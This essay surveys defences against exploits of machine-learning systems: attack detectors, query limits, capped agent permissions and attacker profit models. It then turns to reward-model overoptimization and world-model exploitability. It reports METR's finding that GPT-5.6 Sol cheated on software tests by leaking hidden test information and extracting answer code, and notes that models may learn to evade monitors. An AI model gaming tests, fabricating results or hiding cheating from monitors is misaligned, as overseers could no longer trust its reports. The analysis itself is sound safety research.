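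A newer detector has done better in its designers' tests. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that Feng and colleagues' attack succeeds against it only by adding so much noise that the altered image no longer serves its purpose. But that attack predates the detector, and Chen and colleagues' defence had also survived its designers' attempts to break it.

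False alarms limit how strict a detector can be. If 0.1% of ordinary queries trigger a false alarm, someone who sends a thousand should expect about one, which is enough to lose the account. Chen and colleagues accept that a real service might need a lower rate. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derive upper limits on how many attacks a broad class of such detectors can catch at a given false alarm rate.

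Detection and query limits work best against attacks that need a lot of practice. An attacker limited to 1,000 time steps a day would need about 55 years for the 20 million steps that Gleave and colleagues used against each robot. The same limit would hardly affect Nasr and colleagues' search-based attack on language models, which needed a median of 13 queries to break an undefended agent. Chen and colleagues' detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison before it can raise an alarm, so it would often have caught this attack too late.

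### Attackers who practise on a copy

Query limits and detection don't protect against someone who finds the exploit without querying the deployed system. Chen and colleagues say their detector can't catch attacks prepared on a similar model and offers no protection if the weights leak. Tseng and colleagues report that the cyclic attack, which an adversary learned by playing KataGo, works even on closed-source programs such as Golaxy.

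Chen and colleagues therefore combined their detector with a classifier trained on attacks against other models. Two kinds of attack prepared on a similar model had made the original classifier wrong 74% and 59% of the time, but the retrained one was wrong only 14% and 16% of the time. The retrained classifier was wrong on 15% of unaltered images, so the attacks caused almost no additional errors. But the original classifier had been wrong on only 8% of these images, so retraining nearly doubled the errors on them. The attacks were also standard ones that nobody had adapted to the retrained classifier.

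A service can also answer each query with a model drawn at random from several. Suppose it has three models, and an exploit beats one of them 90% of the time but never beats the other two. The attacker's success rate would fall to 30%. If all three models shared the weakness, the rate would stay at 90%.

If a system chooses at random among three networks, an attacker with copies of all three can train against the mixture and look for a shared weakness. The separately repaired Go networks shared such weaknesses. Randomising helps least when the attacker can retry, since an attack that works 30% of the time needs only three or four attempts on average to succeed.

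Rapid patching shortens the time an exploit works, and the Go repairs suggest that blocking a known attack takes little computation. If attackers take 30 days to find an exploit and the operator blocks it two days after its first use, attackers have a working exploit for two days in every 32.

Patching a system after each attack protects it only if the operator notices the attack, which is likely when the system loses a game but not when it follows a hidden instruction in an email. It also depends on attackers using an exploit as soon as they find it. An attacker with a copy of each new version can prepare in private and save the exploit for one valuable target, and a patch two days later would come too late to protect that target.

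### Limiting what the system may do

An operator can also assume that some attacks will succeed and restrict what they can achieve. The restriction has to be in ordinary software outside the model. If a payment program blocks any transfer above $50, an attacker gains nothing by getting the model to attempt a larger one. The limit works even if the attacker practised on a copy of the model, because it doesn't depend on the model's decisions.

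In a demonstration by OpenAI, its browser agent sent a resignation letter instead of an out-of-office reply. Limiting the agent's access so that it could draft emails but not send them would have prevented this. Requiring the user's approval before sending would have kept the agent more useful, but it works only if users read what they approve, and people who approve dozens of routine messages a day may stop reading them.

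Operators need to limit totals as well as single actions, because an attacker who can't transfer $5,000 at once may be able to transfer $50 a hundred times. Permissions that look harmless separately can also be harmful together. For example, an assistant that is allowed to read private files and open web pages can leak a file by putting its contents into the address of a page that the attacker controls. The operator can prevent this by allowing only approved websites, or by removing the assistant's access to the files while it reads untrusted pages.

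Limiting access suits agents whose useful actions can be separated from the dangerous ones. It does little for a Go program, which must be able to play any legal move, or for a chatbot when the harm is in the answer itself. The software that enforces the limits can also have flaws, but these are ordinary bugs that programmers can fix.

### When an exploit stops being profitable

Attackers who want money will stop when an exploit earns less than it costs. A simple model of their profit is

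profit = *n*(*pg* − *c*) − *F*

where *F* is the cost of finding the exploit, *n* is the number of attempts before the operator blocks it, *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, *g* is the gain from a success, and *c* is the cost of an attempt.

Suppose a shop uses a language model to approve refunds. The numbers here are invented. Finding a message that wins undeserved refunds costs an attacker $2,000. Each attempt needs a new account, which costs $5, and succeeds 40% of the time. The largest refund is $200, and the shop blocks the exploit after 100 attempts.

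| Change by the shop | Attacker's profit |
|---|---|
| None | 100 × (0.4 × $200 − $5) − $2,000 = $5,500 |
| Making accounts cost $30 | 100 × (0.4 × $200 − $30) − $2,000 = $3,000 |
| Blocking the exploit after 25 attempts | 25 × (0.4 × $200 − $5) − $2,000 = −$125 |
| Retraining the model so that 10% of attempts succeed | 100 × (0.1 × $200 − $5) − $2,000 = −$500 |
| Limiting automatic refunds to $50 | 100 × (0.4 × $50 − $5) − $2,000 = −$500 |

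Limiting refunds to a quarter of their old size deters the attacker exactly as much as retraining the model to resist three-quarters of the attacks that used to succeed. With the refund limit, the model is no more robust and 40% of attempts still work, but a rational attacker wouldn't look for the exploit.

An attacker who doesn't have to pay for the search can profit despite the $50 limit. Someone who reads about the exploit online has an *F* of zero and makes $1,500. So does each later attacker, until the shop blocks the exploit. If ten shops use the same model and the same limit, an attacker who pays for one search can use it on all of them and make $13,000. To deter attackers who already have an exploit, the shop has to make the average attempt lose money. With accounts at $5 and a 40% success rate, it would have to limit automatic refunds to less than $12.50.

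The $50 limit also costs the shop money, because employees must handle the larger refunds. If there are 500 of these a month and each costs $4 to handle, the shop spends $2,000 a month. Each exploit would cost it $8,000 without the limit, so the limit is worth it only if attackers would otherwise find a new exploit more than once every four months.

The calculation doesn't apply to attackers who want something other than money. A rival or a hostile government might accept losing $500 to embarrass the shop. If a single success could lead to irreversible harm, for example by producing a working recipe for a biological weapon, *g* may be so large to the attacker that no account fee or query limit would outweigh it.

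## What exploitability means for safety methods that rely on learned judges

Account fees, query limits and refund caps defend against outside attackers, but a developer can also create an adversary inside its own training process. Many proposals for making AI safe use one model to reward, check or filter the output of another, because people are too slow and expensive to judge everything. Training that rewards a model for satisfying a learned judge also rewards it for finding the judge's errors.

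FAR.AI made this argument in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. The essay distinguishes the main system, which is the model that will act in the world, from helpers, which are the models that help train or check it. FAR.AI worries more about exploitable helpers than about an exploitable main system, because a main system with good aims might be able to repair itself, while a faulty helper can give the main system bad aims in the first place.

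### How training creates an adversary without any intention

When Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent against their simulated runner, the algorithm made any behaviour that led to a win more likely. Training against a judge works the same way. The model produces an answer, the judge returns a score, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The algorithm can't distinguish a good answer from a bad one that the judge overrates. If overrated answers score higher, training moves towards them, even if nobody intends this and the model has no concept of a judge. The judge often stays frozen, as the victims did in the attacks on robots and Go programs, and the model can keep trying without penalty.

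FAR.AI subjectively rated several methods on the main system's ability to exploit its helper and on how strongly training would push it to do so.

| Method | Ability | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on scores from a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Using models to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
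| Imitation, strengthened by letting the model consult copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools used only for testing | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Imitation is safer because it doesn't reward the model for fooling a judge, but it also limits the model to roughly human performance. In principle, auditing tools provide no training signal, but a company is unlikely to abandon an expensive model because it failed one test. It will probably adjust the training and test again. Repeating this process selects for models that pass, whether they have improved or the test misses their flaws.

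Training against a learned judge is a search for high scores, and the developer already pays for that search. Finding an exploit within reach of ordinary training therefore adds no expense, whereas an outside attacker has to pay for the search and may lose an account. This makes the claim that exploits are cheap to find easier to satisfy for a judge used in training than for a product on sale.

The damage also lasts longer than it does for a shop, which stops losing money once it blocks a refund exploit. Training can build a judge's error into the main system's weights, where it remains after the developer repairs the judge. Disconnecting the system from the internet doesn't prevent this, because the judge still has to see its output, and limiting the system's permitted actions doesn't change what it has learned. But the developer has more control over the system than a bank has over a thief,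 and can record every query, pause training, or go back to an earlier version of the model.

In 2023 FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve robustness before AI transforms the economy, a 45% chance that they would do so afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. "Solved" meant only that nobody could in practice exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. These numbers are guesses too, but even the people making this argument thought researchers were more likely than not to solve robustness eventually.

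### How a score rises while quality falls

A reward model is a network that scores answers to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers train it on human comparisons, then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Suppose that an answer's quality depends only on its length and equals 8L − L², where L is the length in hundreds of words. The best length is 400 words. The developer has human ratings only for answers of 100, 200 and 300 words, and the reward model fits a straight line to them, 3.33 + 4L.

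| Length in words | True quality | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 7.3 |
| 200 | 12 | 11.3 |
| 300 | 15 | 15.3 |
| 400 | 16 | 19.3 |
| 600 | 12 | 27.3 |
| 800 | 0 | 35.3 |

The reward model's scores are off by at most 0.7 for answers of the lengths it was trained on, and it ranks those answers correctly. Training against it first makes the answers longer and better. Past 400 words, the answers keep getting longer and the score keeps rising by 4 points per hundred words, but quality falls to zero. A developer who watched only the score would think the answers were still improving.

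Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then optimised a language model against a smaller reward model and checked the results with the large one. As optimisation continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, but the large model's score peaked and then fell.

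They measured how far optimisation had moved the model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of its answers before and after. If d is the square root of that divergence, the true score R followed one of two formulas:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the judge picks one. The constant α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly the judge's errors cancel the improvement. Quality peaks at distance d = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results up to 60,000.

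Larger judges had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More data also helped, although judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. The gap between the two scores was about the same whether the language model being optimised had 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters. This is mildly reassuring, but Gao and colleagues tried only those two sizes.

Random errors in the judge can't explain the fall. Suppose a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and that quality and noise follow bell curves of equal width. Each extra point of score then brings half a point of quality on average, so quality still improves. For quality to fall, the errors must grow as the answers move away from the training data, as they do with the straight line. Gao and colleagues blame errors of this kind for most of the fall. They also warn that their models were too weak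 to manipulate a judge deliberately, and that their formulas may fail for models that can.

Some later methods train directly on human comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods well and that correcting for answer length did not remove overoptimization.

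### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of human comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove that in a simplified model the gain in true quality is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of quality among answers, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with M has a simple explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the best of 2M random draws from a bell curve is only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average.

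With p = 1, the limit is 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so collecting 500 times as much data raises the limit by only 37%. The formula also implies that K should grow no faster than the logarithm of M, because the data can't support any further optimisation.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter judge in place of people and trained smaller judges with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The peak gain closely followed the square root of log M (R² = 0.992 for the smallest judge with noise-free labels). For that judge, log M fitted almost as well (R² = 0.990), but M and √M fitted much worse. They selected or reweighted answers that the model had already written and did not train the model. The proof also assumes that the developer chooses which answers to compare before learning anything about their quality, so it doesn't cover a judge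 that keeps receiving new comparisons of the answers that currently fool it.

These measurements support the existence claim for learned judges, but such judges can still be useful, because optimising against a flawed one produces real improvement up to the peak.

### World models and the safe planning horizon

Some systems plan with a world model, a learned predictor of what each action will lead to. The world model is effectively a judge, because planning selects the policy it predicts will do best. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a general result about such planning. The paper's definition of "exploitable" involves no opponent. A world model is exploitable if its predictions favour one policy over another that is actually better.

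The theorem covers any set that contains a policy and all sufficiently small variations on it. Unless all the policies in the set perform equally well in reality or equally well in the world model, the model either ranks them exactly by their real performance or reverses the order of at least one pair. This holds even if the set contains only near-optimal policies.

To see why, imagine a policy with two adjustable probabilities, x and y. In reality only raising x helps, but in the world model only raising y does. Raising x slightly and lowering y slightly then makes the policy better in reality and worse in the model. A step like this exists wherever the direction of steepest improvement in reality differs from the one in the model. If the directions agree everywhere, the two rankings of policies also agree, though showing this takes up most of the proof.

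So almost any imperfection is enough for some reversal, but the two policies might differ by a trivial amount. The researchers therefore also calculate how far ahead a system can plan before large reversals become possible. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the world model's probability for any result of any action. A reversal counts as serious if reality and the model each prefer their own choice by more than ε. The safe horizon is then

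H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

The effective horizon is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the plan. It equals 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If it is at most H, no serious reversal is possible.

If we tolerate reversals worth one step's maximum reward (ε = 1), an error of 1% gives a safe horizon of 11 steps. Cutting the error to 0.01% extends the horizon to 101 steps, only about nine times longer. With a 1% error and a horizon of 100 steps, the formula allows for reversals of about 50 points, and no policy can earn more than 100. A developer also has to know the largest error anywhere, which is much harder to measure than the average error on familiar data.

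Reward hacking is the same kind of reversal, with a faulty reward function in place of a faulty world model. The theorem covers both, so a reward model must also misrank some pair of policies unless it ranks them all correctly. Any case of world-model exploitation can be recast as reward hacking, because there is always a reward function that makes the same mistake about the same two policies. The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose the true reward is for pressing a left button, the reward model rewards pressing a right one, and neither reward depends on what happens next. A world model's errors about consequences couldn't produce that mistake.

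If the system is restricted to a finite list of policies, then under mild conditions there is an imperfect reward function that doesn't reverse the ranking of any two of them. The same conditions don't guarantee this for world models. The theorem is an existence result, so it doesn't establish how long training would take to find a reversal.

### Cheating in the tests of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it added code to its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

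| How METR counts the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust, and 270 hours is far beyond the range its tasks can measure. The spread reflects the method of measurement more than the model's abilities. An evaluator who hadn't noticed the cheating would have reported a time horizon at least 24 times as long as the one the standard rule gives.

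The model exploited software tests and their surroundings rather than a learned judge, and METR doesn't report that the model had trained on these tasks, so this isn't a direct case of an over-optimised reward model. Earlier training may have rewarded passing tests by any means, but METR doesn't establish that, and it notes that the wording of prompts can also affect how often a model cheats. The case does show that a model can exploit a check the first time it encounters one, without a long search. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's system card as acknowledging "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

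METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was so visible. OpenAI had avoided training the model on its written reasoning, which would have given it a reason to hide its intentions, and OpenAI's monitoring had caught relevant incidents. But METR would worry more if later models seemed much better behaved, because they might have learned to evade detection. If a developer penalises only the cheating that a monitor catches, training can reduce the cheating or make it harder to see, and the monitor's count falls either way. (OpenAI's lawyers had to approve the post, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.)

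### Updating the judge or stopping sooner

A judge can have exploitable errors and still be good enough, because the errors matter only if they lead to harmful behavior. FAR.AI gives the example of a self-driving car whose reward model assigns 1 point for arriving, 3 for circling the block when it sees certain stickers on road signs, and −10 for crashing. Someone could use the stickers to waste the passengers' time, but the reward model still trains the car to avoid crashes.

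Developers usually respond to a harmful error by updating the judge with new human comparisons while the model trains. Gao and colleagues estimate from their formula that replacing the judge at k evenly spaced points raises the final quality by β · d · log k, so each doubling of the number of judges adds the same amount. They derived this under simplifying assumptions and did not test it. Updating also does not reduce the part of the gap that comes from random noise.

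A developer who updates a judge doesn't need to run a separate search for attacks, as the defenders in Go did, because the model is already producing them as answers. The developer needs only people who can recognise them. This weakens the persistence claim, provided that the raters aren't fooled too. Raters have been wrong before, approving a robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. KataGo is another reason for caution, because training it on known rings left it vulnerable to others. Researchers could test persistence directly by recording how much training it takes to fool each successive judge, with people checking the results.

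FAR.AI also suggests resetting the main system to an earlier version after each update to the judge and retraining it with the new judge. The judge can then have an exploitable error at first, as long as the update corrects it. If the old and new judges lead to very different models, that suggests one of the training runs exploited an error.

Stopping training early limits the search for the judge's errors but doesn't fix them, just as limiting an attacker's queries does. The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured is good evidence that it works. This supports the deployment claim, since the same judge is useful under light optimisation but becomes misleading when optimisation is heavy. The equivalent for a world model is planning fewer steps ahead.

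It is hard to know when to stop optimising, because the developer sees the judge's score and not the true quality. Periodically asking people to rate a sample of answers would show when true quality peaks, if the raters are reliable. A fixed limit on KL divergence is cheaper but cruder. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar improvement, and they note that a small but well-aimed change can greatly alter behaviour within a tight limit. In their experiments, penalising divergence acted much like stopping early and gave no better quality at a given divergence. Any such limit also gives up whatever improvement a better judge would have allowed.

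### Combining judges and checking answers

A developer can use several judges and act on the lowest score, or treat any disagreement as a warning. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which combining reward models reduced over-optimisation, one of them subtitled "reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Using several judges helps only if they make different errors. Ten reward models that had all fitted the same straight line between length and score on short answers would all give their highest scores to the 800-word answer.

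FAR.AI therefore recommends using judges of different kinds, such as one that tests behaviour and one that examines the network's internal activity. An exploit then has to work against all of them at once, which should take more searching and so counts against the claim that exploits take little searching to find. But training against the combined score amounts to a search for errors that the judges share. Keeping one judge out of training and using it only as an alarm is safer, though this protection weakens if the developer keeps retraining until the alarm stops.

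Recognising an exploit may also be easier than producing one, as FAR.AI concedes. Checking is often easier in mathematics, where a proof may take years to find but a program can verify each step in seconds. A judge of that kind may have no errors that training could exploit, which would make it an exception to the existence claim for the tasks it covers. A learned judge may first need examples of an exploit, like the small network that predicted the results of the passing attack on KataGo after training on such games. The persistence claim still applies unless a judge can recognise an exploit without first being shown examples of it.

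Software tests are also easy to run, but GPT-5.6 Sol could sometimes pass them without doing the task. Many of the tasks for which developers want a learned judge have no automatic check. METR's next update, in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included some of these tasks. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. The models made these errors even though no one had trained another model to exploit them.
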